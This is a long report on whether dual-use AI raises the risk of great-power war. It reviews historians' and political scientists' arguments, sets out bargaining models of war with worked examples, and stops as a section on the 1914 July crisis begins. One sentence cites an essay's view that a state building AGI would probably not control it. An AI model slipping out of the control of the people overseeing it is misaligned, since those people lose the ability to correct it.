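# Does dual-use AI make great-power war more likely? Technology and the causes of war

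## What it would mean for a technology to cause a war

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Railways carried holidaymakers and infantry, and nuclear physics led to both power stations and bombs. Artificial intelligence (AI) is more thoroughly dual-use than most technologies, since much the same software can summarise a company's contracts or a spy agency's intercepts. Armies are adopting AI, but whether that makes war between great powers more likely is disputed. A great power is a state able to fight the strongest other states on its own. Today the term mainly covers the United States and China, and most writers add Russia.

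Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones, plan operations, and attack or defend computer networks. The retired US Air Force general Robert Latiff wrote in *Technology as a Challenge to Peace* (2022) that intelligence is the natural place to start using AI, because drones and other sensors collect far more than human analysts can look at. In cyber operations, AI's attraction is speed. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, expects armed forces to adopt it fastest, and most dangerously, in that field. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI operates natively in software and that cyber operations don't have to wait for supply lines.

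AI is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity, rather than a weapon like a battleship. It spreads through a whole economy and reaches armies by many routes, some of them slow and indirect. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that the political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks such a technology could favour first movers and states that can build it into their forces on a large scale. Questions about causes are also harder to answer for a general-purpose technology, because an army's adoption of electricity has no single date, whereas historians can date a battleship's launch and count how many were built.

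The term "arms race" fits the American and Chinese effort in AI badly, though commentators often use it. In the strict sense, an arms race is a rapid military build-up by two rivals at once, each in response to the other. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that only a minority of the AI capabilities that states pursue are entirely military, and that arms, unlike AI, do not raise productivity once made. Scharre rejects the term because AI spending is too small, at roughly 1% of the US defence budget by his estimate. He prefers "adoption competition", which he expects the organisation best able to absorb the technology to win. AI could still have a large military effect despite its small share of the budget, since private companies pay for much of the research. Because competition in AI differs from an arms race, findings about battleships or missiles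 apply to it only in part.

Talk of a race better fits artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, military and intelligence leaders see it as perhaps the largest change in warfare since nuclear weapons, and fear that the first country to get it would gain a lead no rival could close. The essay calls these motives largely unstated, so the claim is hard to check. It also considers the race a mistake, because the state that built AGI would probably not control it.

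### Four claims about technology and war

Someone who says that technology and war go together may mean at least four different things.

Armies can use a technology in a war that it did not cause. In 1991, for example, American forces used precision-guided bombs against Iraq to great effect. The military ethicist George Lucas (2022), in *From Future War to Future Peace*, picks this case because the bombs clearly did not start the fighting. Iraq had invaded Kuwait for political reasons, and if anything the bombs helped to end the war.

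War also speeds up technology. The historian Alex Roland writes in *War and Technology* (2009) that the Second World War was the first in which the weapons at the end differed significantly from those at the beginning. Between 1939 and 1945 the belligerents introduced jet aircraft, guided missiles, microwave radar, the proximity fuse and the atomic bomb. Here war led to invention, so wars and inventions would cluster in time even if no invention had ever started a war.

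Another claim is that technology changes how armies fight. Chariots appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, and states from Egypt to Mesopotamia either adopted them or, according to Roland, dropped out of interstate war. Chariots dominated warfare in the region for most of a millennium.

The remaining claim is that technology makes wars start. Tsar Nicholas II made the classic version of this claim in 1898, when he warned that the endless building of arms would "inevitably lead to the cataclysm which it is desired to avert". Latiff (2022), in *Book excerpt*, quotes the warning and notes that Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary all built up their forces in the twenty years before 1914. This sequence fits the Tsar's prediction, but it fits equally well with the possibility that governments armed because they already expected to fight.

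Only the claim about starting wars is at issue here. Political scientists distinguish war onset, meaning whether a war starts, from the conduct of war, meaning how the sides fight. The two are easy to confuse when a weapon is new and frightening. Film of a drone strike and a count of the targets a program proposes in a day are both evidence about conduct. They bear on onset only if a further argument links how a war would go to the decision to start it.

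### Roland's open door

Roland bases his account on the distinction between war, a condition in which a state may find itself, and warfare, which is what its forces then do. He argues that technology shapes warfare more than any other outside influence does. To illustrate this, he imagines Sun Tzu and Alexander the Great commanding the coalition in Afghanistan in 2008. Both would know what to do about terrain, surprise and the concentration of force, and Alexander had campaigned there. But aircraft, satellites and GPS would baffle them, and a sergeant on their operations staff could use them better.

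But Roland denies that technology determines how a war goes or who wins it. The chariot is his best evidence. At Kadesh in 1275 BCE, the Egyptians and the Hittites fought a one-day battle with an estimated 5,000 chariots, and it settled nothing. Within a century the chariot had lost its dominance. Historians still disagree about whether the cause was iron weapons in the hands of infantry, better infantry tactics, the very high price of horses, or the wave of raids and migrations that swept the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE.

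Instead of determinism, Roland offers the medievalist Lynn White's view that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. White was writing in 1962 about the stirrup. In the eighth century the Frankish leader Charles Martel took land from the Church and gave it to a new class of mounted warriors. An older theory held that he got the idea from his victory over Muslim raiders at Poitiers in 732. White showed that the confiscations began before the battle, and suggested that the stirrup, then new to Europe, had inspired Martel by making the charge with a lance so effective. White called the stirrup a catalyst that would have had other results in a society with other ingredients, though critics took him to be claiming that it produced feudalism.

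Roland adds that people also choose which technologies to develop. Between the world wars, Britain and the United States, separated by water from continental Europe, developed strategic bombers. The continental powers had access to the same science but concentrated on fighters to control the air over battlefields close to home. People who are eager to use a technology can also pay others to develop it, which is roughly how Roland understands the military-industrial complex, President Eisenhower's name for the close ties between the armed forces and arms makers. He warns that those involved may eventually end up in situations that they would not otherwise have chosen and that do not serve their interests.

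That warning fits poorly with his slogan that technology shapes "warfare, not war", and so do other passages. Roland says that fortifications sometimes ensured that conflicts never happened, and that the hydrogen bomb may prove to be the long-sought weapon that stops wars. His earlier paper *Technology and War*, written for a 1997 conference, goes further and gives nuclear weapons the main credit for an 82% fall in war casualties between 1950 and 1995. The figure is weak evidence about onset, because casualties measure how bloody wars are rather than how often they begin, and because 1950, when the Korean War broke out, is a high starting point. Still, if a weapon can stop a war from starting, then technology affects onset, and something that can lower the chance of war can presumably raise it too. If technology only opens a door, it doesn't compel anyone to go to war, but it can still influence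 whether they do.

### The quarrel over determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and then shapes society. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism of each other's work. According to *Dilemmas of Determinism*, philosophers of technology a generation ago were among the strongest believers in technology as a force in history, while historians of technology attacked the idea in every form they could find. They disagreed partly because they worked at different scales. A historian who spends years studying one arsenal sees engineers quarrelling and generals changing their minds, while a philosopher who looks at five centuries sees that guns spread everywhere.

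Military historians largely stayed out of the debate over technological determinism. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, thinks their work suffered as a result, because a writer who never examines determinism can adopt it without noticing. He thinks the risk is greatest in writing about "revolutions in military affairs", the supposed moments when new methods of fighting overturn the old ones and technology gets much of the credit. He adds that soldiers and politicians often see technology as transformative too. After weighing two colleagues' opposed papers on premodern and modern warfare, Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, concluded that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic and that historians should replace the term with more careful words for what shapes a war. That may well be right, but it settles little about how wars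 start, since hardly anyone believes that a weapon can force a government to attack.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to rescue what was sound in technological determinism. His typology sorts determinist claims by how far they hold that technology develops on its own and how strongly they hold that it shapes society. He argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right, at different scales. He also proposed a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, in which states choose their technologies freely but in competition with one another. A state that passes over what works grows weaker or poorer than its rivals, and eventually copies them or loses its place to them. Over a long enough period the surviving states come to resemble one another, although none was forced to make a particular choice at any one moment.

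The history of the chariot, which Roland offers as a case against determinism, is close to what Dafoe's version of determinism predicts. States adopted the chariot or ceased to compete, which is the selection Dafoe describes, and they gave it up when it no longer helped them win.

Dafoe's theory gives a good reason to expect every great power to adopt AI, including the reluctant ones, but no reason to expect them to fight. It starts from competition between armed states and explains why they adopt technologies. Concluding that universal adoption will lead to war requires a further argument that the theory doesn't provide.

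The most ambitious attempt to supply that step was *A Study of War* (1942) by Quincy Wright, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, which drew on about fifteen years of work and 66 studies by his group. Wright divided the history of war into four stages and gave each a driving force: instinct among animals, group customs in primitive societies, the international system among civilised states, and technology in the modern world, from about 1500. As Roland pointed out in his 1997 paper, this gives technology the same role as instinct, which implies that it causes modern war. Wright did not want to claim that, and he listed the drives of modern war as political, economic, cultural and religious. His scheme therefore implied a determinism that his own analysis could not support.

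In Roland's summary, later scholars mostly treat technology and modern war as two results of modernity, by which they mean capitalism, secular and rational habits of thought, and a more fluid society. A possible common cause complicates every kind of evidence on this subject. If industrial growth gives a state both better weapons and wider ambitions, weapons and wars will increase together, though the weapons may have played no part in causing the wars. Similarly, China's AI and its quarrels with the United States grew in the same years, but that alone doesn't show that AI contributed to the quarrels.

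### Latiff against Lucas

The most direct recent argument about technology and the onset of war began with Latiff's book *Future Peace*. Its thesis is that new technologies "make war easier and are making matters worse" (quoted in Jenkins 2022, *Cheap War and What It Will Do*). In the published excerpt, Latiff writes that Americans in particular have long felt something near religious awe at new machines, and that leaders who feel it about weapons come to think themselves invincible. He saw this himself in 1986, when he was one of a few officers who worked for days on a handful of words for President Reagan's State of the Union address, announcing a hypersonic aircraft that might also have served as a weapon. The advertised schedule was three years, but Ben Rich, a celebrated Lockheed aircraft designer, doubted that anyone could build it in fifty.

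Latiff also cites an estimate from the work of the political scientist Jonathan Caverley that a rise of one standard deviation in average defence spending is associated with a fourfold increase in the risk of military aggression. The association is large, but it does not quite isolate the effect of new technology. Defence spending also covers items such as boots and pensions, and a government that means to use force has every reason to spend more beforehand.

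Jenkins, a philosopher, restates the argument in economic terms. People demand more of a good when it gets cheaper, and war has come to seem cheap. He grants that wars now cost more money, with recent American wars running into the trillions of dollars. But he argues that voters feel less of the burden, because the government borrows the money and a volunteer force of about 1% of the population takes the physical risk. Neither government borrowing nor a volunteer army is a technology, though. It is also not obvious that the argument applies to wars between great powers. It describes wars of choice against weak opponents, such as the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Neither the United States nor China would expect a war between them to be cheap, unless it had persuaded itself that new weapons would make the war short.

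Lucas accepts nearly all of Latiff's description but rejects the conclusion that new weapons make wars more frequent, which he calls an inference and "barely a plausible induction". He argues that wars have political and economic origins and happen when adversaries fail to compromise, not because someone has found a military use for a new technology. The telescope, he says, helped the Venetian navy against the Ottomans but did not make naval war more common. He asks for an example of a war that anyone fought because drones or precision-guided weapons existed, and finds none. At best, he thinks, one could point to a war that technology prevented, since many people credit the nuclear stand-off with averting a third world war. In his view, people who think new weapons make wars more frequent have confused the causes and frequency of war with its character.

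Lucas also considers the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the Hamas attack of October 2023, and says that technological innovation caused neither. He could include them because the essay first appeared in February 2024, although the journal issue is dated 2022.

In his reply, Latiff fully agreed that wars are political, and conceded that if he had said technologies cause more of them, he had sent the wrong message. He believes, though he admits it is hard to prove, that unquestioning faith in new weapons contributes to leaders' decisions to fight. Vladimir Putin had boasted of missiles that would make Russia unstoppable, and if he believed this, it may have influenced his decision to invade Ukraine. In the Gaza case, trust in technology may have given Israel, the defending side, a false sense of safety. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article on the idea of winning wars with more machines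 and fewer people, supports his broader claim. It argues that new military capabilities have always produced illusions of control and flawed peacetime theories of how to win.

He probably conceded more than he had to. If Putin would have held back without the missiles, or without his faith in them, then the missiles contributed to the war. They did so through his beliefs, which is how most things influence political decisions. The claims that wars are political and that weapons help to start them conflict only if each war has a single cause. Calculations about what force can achieve are part of politics, and several standard explanations of why states fight depend on them.

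Lucas's essay does not consistently support its thesis. He says that nuclear weapons prevented a world war, which is the kind of counterfactual he calls hard to establish when Latiff relies on it. He also argues that low casualties and a volunteer army together insulate the public from its leaders' choices, leaving a contented public to imagine that a show of force is simpler than diplomacy. Precision weapons provide the low casualties, and a factor that has this effect only in combination with another is still a cause. By the end, he warns that AI and cyber weapons increasingly create risks of accident and political misperception, both of which can lead to war.

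Lucas's objection holds only as a point about the burden of proof. *Future Peace* is largely about why leaders resort to force, but Lucas argues that the evidence for Latiff's fears about technology has to come at least partly from the descriptions of weapons in his earlier book, *Future War*. Descriptions of weapons cannot show that wars have become more frequent. But Lucas goes from "no decisive evidence" to "not at all", which does not follow. Missing evidence counts against an effect only if someone has looked where the effect would show, and it would not show in a list of famous wars and their political causes.

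### Contribution without compulsion

The rest of this report uses a more workable, counterfactual standard. A technology contributes to war if, other things equal, war between the same states over the same dispute would have been less likely without it. The technology doesn't have to be necessary or sufficient for war, since the states might have fought without it or kept the peace with it. Drunk driving causes crashes in the same sense, even though most drunk drivers get home and some sober drivers crash.

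Lucas's challenge is too demanding, as some invented figures show. Suppose that two rivals run a 1% risk of war each year, and that a new technology raises it to 1.5%. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one war rises from about 18% to about 26%, which is a serious increase if the rivals have nuclear weapons. But the most likely outcome is still twenty years of peace, with a probability of 82% without the technology and 74% with it, so a peaceful record would barely help an observer judge whether the technology had raised the risk. Across a large number of such pairs, all with the technology, it would account for about a third of the wars. Each war would also have a political quarrel behind it, and there might be no way to identify the third that would not otherwise have happened.

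Keeping "other things equal" means holding fixed the conditions that existed before the technology and might have produced both it and the war, such as an old territorial claim or a rival's economic growth. What the technology itself changes, including leaders' confidence and their fear of falling behind, must be allowed to vary, because the technology may influence war through those changes. The effect may also depend on who has the technology. Lucas specifies in his nuclear example that both sides had access to the weapons, and the same weapons might have had the opposite effect if only one side had them. A world in which both great powers have AI may be safer or more dangerous than one in which neither does, and a world in which one is well ahead may differ from both.

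Historians cannot rerun history, but they can sometimes compare two places that received the same technology. In *Guns and Government*, Morillo (1995) compared sixteenth-century Europe and Japan to ask whether guns had caused the military revolutions in both. His question was about how armies changed, but a similar comparison could test claims about why wars begin, provided that the cases were alike in the relevant ways. Great-power wars are so few that good matches are scarce.

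A technology can also make war more likely in some ways and less likely in others. It might deter a deliberate attack while making an accidental one more likely, or frighten one government into caution while tempting another to strike early. The standard concerns the net effect, so finding one way AI could lead to war, or one way it could prevent war, does not settle the question.

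## How new technology could turn a dispute into a war: the formal models

Wars are costly even for the winner, so two governments that could foresee the result of a war would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) made the question of why governments still fight the starting point for much of the later formal work. He argues that two common explanations don't answer it: no world government prevents states from using force, and a government may well expect to gain more from a war than it loses. Neither fact explains why the two sides don't find a settlement that gives each what it expects from the war and saves the cost.

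In his example, two people are dividing $100, but each could instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to fighting.

The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, both claim a province. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost each side a share c of what the province is worth to it. War is then worth p − c to A and 1 − p − c to B. These add up to 1 − 2c, so a peaceful deal leaves 2c more to divide than war does. With even odds and c = 0.10, both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.40 and 0.60 of the province to a war. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range.

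Now suppose that A acquires a better gun, which raises its chance of winning to 0.8, and that both governments know this. The bargaining range moves to between 0.70 and 0.90 but stays the same width. B should give up part of the province through negotiation, without a war. In this model, a technology that makes one side stronger changes how the province is divided, but it leads to war only if it also stops the two sides from reaching or keeping a deal.

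The model assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that many of the disputes that look all-or-nothing are so by nature. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and the United States bought Alaska from Russia. Nationalism has since made territory harder to trade, but that obstacle comes from domestic politics, not from the land itself. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that even two claimants to an indivisible prize would do better to draw lots, with the same odds as a war would give them, than to fight, although the loser of the draw could still go to war.

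### When each side expects to win

Suppose A and B each believe they would win with probability 0.65, and that war would cost each 0.10. Neither will accept less than 0.55, so together they demand at least 1.10, and no division satisfies both. In general, a deal becomes impossible when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs. Here the sum exceeds 1 by 0.30, and the combined costs are 0.20.

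Something like this happened before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japanese forces, and it also knew how far its own army's reforms had gone. Russia refused serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan would not dare to fight. Japan could hardly correct the mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a full explanation of how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

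Secrecy alone does not explain such wars, since both governments could gain by sharing what they know. The explanation also requires a motive to mislead, and bargaining creates one because a state that looks stronger gets better terms. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (OscarD, 2025), the Soviet Union purportedly flew the same fighters over a parade more than once so that foreigners would overcount them. When every state has reason to exaggerate, even an honest statement of strength is not very convincing.

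A secret weapon can create this kind of disagreement. So can a well-known weapon that nobody has used in a major war, because analysts on the two sides may study it and draw different conclusions. Fearon attributes this second case to the limits of human reasoning, not to a lack of information, and suggests that it may matter more than secrecy. If secrecy were the main problem, a leader whose enemy refused to back down should conclude that the enemy was probably stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although they very often revise their views of an enemy's willingness to fight.

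New arms can also reduce uncertainty. Coe and Dalton point out in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* that a build-up may leave a rival unsure how far the military balance has shifted, but may also convince the rival that the other side's forces are ready and able to fight.

War is possible even when both sides agree about their strength. Suppose that the odds are even, but A doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.05 or 0.25, which are equally likely. B will accept a demand for 0.55 of the province in either case, but it will accept a demand for 0.75 only if its cost is high, and will otherwise fight. If A's own cost is 0.10, a war is worth 0.40 to it, and the larger demand is worth 0.575 on average, more than the 0.55 it could get without risking war. So A accepts a 50% chance of war in the hope of a better deal. If A's cost were 0.20, the larger demand would be worth only 0.525, and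 A would demand 0.55 instead.

B cannot solve this by announcing that it would fight, because it would say the same if it were bluffing. Mobilising troops or signing an alliance is more convincing, since a bluffing state would be reluctant to take on the burden. But these steps persuade partly because they carry a real risk of war.

Powell thinks this account gives an odd reading of some cases. In the usual models of this type, a state that knew everything about its enemy would always prefer to make whatever concession would satisfy it, because a deal saves the cost of fighting. But Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. By then, Britain had no reason to think a deal would last.

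### When it pays to strike first

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will have reason to break it. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

Technology can put states in this position if it gives a large advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.35 if B did. The gain from striking first is 0.30, and their costs still add up to 0.20. A surprise attack is worth 0.55 to each side, so again they need 1.10 between them. No deal holds when the gain from striking first exceeds their combined costs.

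The figures match those for mutual optimism, where two states each expect to win the same war with probability 0.65. Those states cannot both be right, and better information would help them. Here both estimates are correct, because each is for a war in which that state strikes first. An even split would give each side 0.50, while a war that both began at the same moment would give each only 0.40. Both sides know this, but neither can rely on the split, because the other could do better by attacking without warning.

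A pre-emptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. In the extreme case above, a state would want to attack even without that belief. Fearon doubts that governments often face such a case. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would keep. Suppose that two states are evenly matched, that striking first adds only 0.05 to a state's chances of winning, and that each side overrates its own chances by 0.075. If war costs each side 0.10, neither the advantage nor the optimism alone would rule out a deal. Together they raise the smallest share each side would accept to 0.525, and the two shares add up to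 more than the whole.

The effect of an offensive advantage on the risk of war depends on the kind of advantage. A technology that lowers the attacker's costs without improving its odds of winning shrinks the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, but it doesn't create a commitment problem. A technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, would also be called an offensive advantage. Yet it could discourage war, because governments that care most about survival dislike that gamble.

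### When one side is about to grow stronger

A shift in power can produce a war that both sides foresee and would like to avoid. Suppose the province yields a benefit of 1 every year and a war would settle its ownership for good. A's chance of winning is p1 this year and will rise to p2 next year and stay there. Both governments value each year's benefit at a fraction d of the previous year's, so holding the province forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10 if d = 0.9.

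If B attacks now, it expects 1 − p1 − c a year, which is worth (1 − p1 − c)/(1 − d) in total.

If B waits, A can try to buy it off, but the most A can give up this year is the whole province, worth 1 to B. From next year, A can get p2 − c a year by fighting and cannot commit to accepting less, so B can count on at most 1 − p2 + c a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(1 − p2 + c)/(1 − d) to B.

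B attacks if the first total is larger. Multiplying both totals by 1 − d gives

1 − p1 − c > (1 − d) + d(1 − p2 + c)

and the right-hand side simplifies to 1 − d·p2 + d·c. Rearranging leaves the condition for an attack:

**d·p2 − p1 > c(1 + d)**

The left side measures the discounted shift in power, and the right side depends on the cost of war. The formula is a special case of Powell's result that bargaining breaks down whenever power shifts by more than the surplus a peaceful deal would save.

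With d = 0.9 and even odds at the start (p1 = 0.5), some cases work out as follows.

| A's later chance, p2 | Cost to each side, c | d·p2 − p1 | c(1 + d) | B's value of attacking | B's value of waiting, at most | Does B attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 4.0 | 3.7 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.285 | 3.5 | 4.15 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 4.0 | 5.5 | No |
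| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0 | 5.5 | No |

The last row roughly represents nuclear war. If war causes each side losses equal to half the value of the stakes, their combined losses equal the full value, and a war at even odds is worth nothing to either. No shift in power is then large enough to make B attack, even one that would make A certain to win.

These figures assume that B gets the best terms it could hope for after the shift. In Fearon's version, A dictates the terms once it is strong, and much smaller shifts are enough to make B attack. With a total cost equivalent to c = 0.10, a rise to about 0.57 is enough, compared with about 0.77 in the version above. Between those two values, the outcome depends on how hard A would press its advantage, which is difficult to predict.

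B's attack would be preventive, meaning that it is intended to stop a rival from growing stronger. Fearon stresses that a state in B's position fears the peace it will have to accept later and need not expect an invasion. He notes that even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait in 1990 to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over the United States because the country relied on oil.

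The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 in three yearly steps of 0.1, waiting could be worth about 4.9 to B, compared with 4.0 for attacking, so peace would hold. Slower growth gives A more time to make concessions. This is a reason to worry more about a technology that arrives suddenly than about one that adds a little to a country's strength each year.

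The risk of war also depends on whether the rival can see the shift coming. Coe and Dalton note that a delay between seeking arms and deploying them encourages the state that is about to become weaker to attack in the meantime. If that state can build up at the same pace, doing so prevents the shift and removes the motive for war. A rising state might also limit its new strength or give some of it away to avoid an attack. Fearon finds a precedent in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals comparable gains.

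Sometimes the object in dispute is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the advantage to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Such a concession shifts power towards the side that receives it, which makes its next demand harder to refuse. Powell treats first-strike advantages in the same way, since a state that negotiates when it could attack gives its enemy the chance to strike first. He argues that large, sudden shifts in power explain all of these cases.

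### Cheaper war and expensive peace

A technology that reduces the losses from war lowers c, which makes peace harder to keep in every version of the model. If c falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the bargaining range halves. Deals then become impossible with half as much mutual optimism, or with a first-strike advantage half as large. A smaller expected shift in power is also enough to trigger a preventive war. Starting from even odds, B would attack if it expected A's chance of winning to rise to 0.66, whereas before it had to reach 0.77.

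This strengthens Latiff and Jenkins's argument about war with low losses, with one restriction. As long as both sides would lose something by fighting, some deal is better for both than war, so low losses don't start a war by themselves. But they narrow the range of such deals, so other problems can more easily lead to war.

Fearon defines the cost of fighting, c, relative to what a state could gain, so raising the value of what is in dispute has the same effect as making fighting less costly. A technology could therefore lower c without changing any weapons if it made the disputed territory worth more. And if leaders decide on war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the burden, only the part of the cost that leaders feel affects the decision. Fearon considers this very important in practice but leaves it out of his model, which treats each state as a single actor.

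Coe and Dalton argue that a higher level of arms on both sides encourages war in two ways. It makes peace more expensive, and it lowers the extra cost of fighting because the states have already paid for much of what they need. Suppose that A and B must each spend 0.10 of the province's value on arms every year to deter the other, and that a war costing each of them the same share would permanently end that need. Peace and war then both leave 0.80 to divide. A deal no longer offers the saving that normally makes it attractive, even though the two sides agree about everything and neither is rising.

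### The security dilemma and the offence-defence balance

States arm against each other partly because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. The best-known treatment is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which uses as one illustration a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum argued that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The author favoured building and, Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

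The author also called the same kind of railway defensive when it was British and offensive when it was Russian. Jervis thought the dilemma would be milder if states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Railways, like most dual-use technologies, make that hard.

Fear of falling behind makes the dilemma worse. American officials and scientists debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its opponents thought the United States could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, while its supporters warned that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed more about how vulnerable the United States would be than about Soviet intentions.

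Fearon objects that the security dilemma does not by itself explain war. It shows why states build weapons that frighten their neighbours, but there are still settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. The objection is sound, though the dilemma remains important because rivals who arm out of fear may produce the sudden shifts in power, first-strike advantages and costly peace that prevent a settlement.

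The other condition Jervis considered was the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given the technology of the day. If defence is easier, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. Van Evera argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that war is much more likely when conquest is easy.

Keir Lieber and other critics reply that the offense-defense balance is hard to measure, which also hampers statistical tests, and that leaders misjudge it. Even supporters of the theory define the balance in different ways. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) compares several definitions. One is the amount an attacker must spend for every dollar spent by the defender, and another is the probability that a determined attacker would conquer a target with similar resources. Analysts must also choose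 whether to count money or armoured divisions, and whether success means taking some land or all of it.

Defenders of the theory can answer that beliefs matter, not the actual balance. Jervis wrote that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their actual situation, and Karl Mueller makes a similar point about AGI in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). This fits the bargaining model, in which governments act on their own estimates of p and c. A general staff that wrongly expects a quick victory will behave as if p were high and c were low until the fighting proves otherwise.

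However, if leaders act on beliefs that are often wrong, nobody can work out the risk of war from a weapon's properties alone. An analyst would also need to know what the leaders on each side think the weapon can do, and why. The true balance would still strongly affect how a war went, but how much it affected whether one began would depend on how well leaders understood it.

The balance may also change while the technology stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe find in simple models that when both sides invest more, the growth first helps the attacker and later the defender. A wall along half of a border is of little use because attackers can go around it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and German forces took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the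 defence might well have fared better if both sides had had twice the resources.

They find the same pattern in a model of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. At first, extra effort helps attackers find flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds so many that few remain. The result depends on whether the defender can cover most of the openings. They consider this unlikely for missile defence but possible against swarms of drones. If they are right, the first wars in which armies use a new weapon may be a poor guide to whether it will favour attackers or defenders once both sides have it in large numbers.

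*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which states do best when defence is strong and worst when attackers have a middling advantage. When attackers have a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. When the advantage is middling, states must spend heavily on arms to keep the peace, and the wars that do occur are large. A technology could therefore raise the probability of war while lowering its expected harm, or do the reverse.

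### How much the models can settle

In the models, a technology's effect on the onset of war depends on how suddenly it shifts power, how much it rewards a first strike and how it changes the losses and expense of fighting. The models give little reason to worry about military strength in itself. They do not show how often real disputes meet their conditions for war. Fearon accepts that states always have secrets and always lack a world government, so these facts alone cannot explain why some disputes end in war and others do not.

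In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If the outcome depends on what each side doesn't know about the other, an outside observer can hardly expect to predict it. The models may still show what makes war more likely, which is all the counterfactual standard requires.

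Even that requires a figure for the cost of war. Coe and Dalton observe that every theory of war they know of treats this cost as important, yet researchers have no general measure of it. They found comprehensive estimates for only a handful of countries in a few wars. The gap matters because in the worked examples, raising the cost c from 0.10 to 0.15 was enough to turn a preventive attack into peace.

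Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, regards the practical importance of his mechanism as an open question. The mechanism seems to need a very large shift in power, and a state that foresees one can offset part of it by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical support he could cite came from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to undo. But a party can lose control of a legislature overnight by losing a few seats, and it is much less clear what would shift military power between two countries so fast.

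At least one prediction also fits poorly with history. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) says the standard models imply that a rising state should avoid war, since it will be in a better position later. But the paper counts Germany and Japan in the Second World War among the important cases of weak and rising states that went to war.

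## Railways, battleships and oil: cases from before 1945

In the bargaining models, a new technology makes war more likely if it shifts power quickly, rewards whoever moves first, or makes leaders expect few losses from fighting. Whether leaders have gone to war for these reasons depends on what they knew and feared. Four cases from before 1945 offer evidence: the railways of July 1914, the Anglo-German race in battleships, an earlier naval race between Britain and France, and the American oil embargo on Japan. For each case, this section covers what the technology changed, what leaders believed, what else divided them, and whether war was likely anyway.

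### Railways and the July crisis

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with German backing, set out to crush it. Russia supported Serbia, and France supported Russia. By early August the great powers of Europe were at war.

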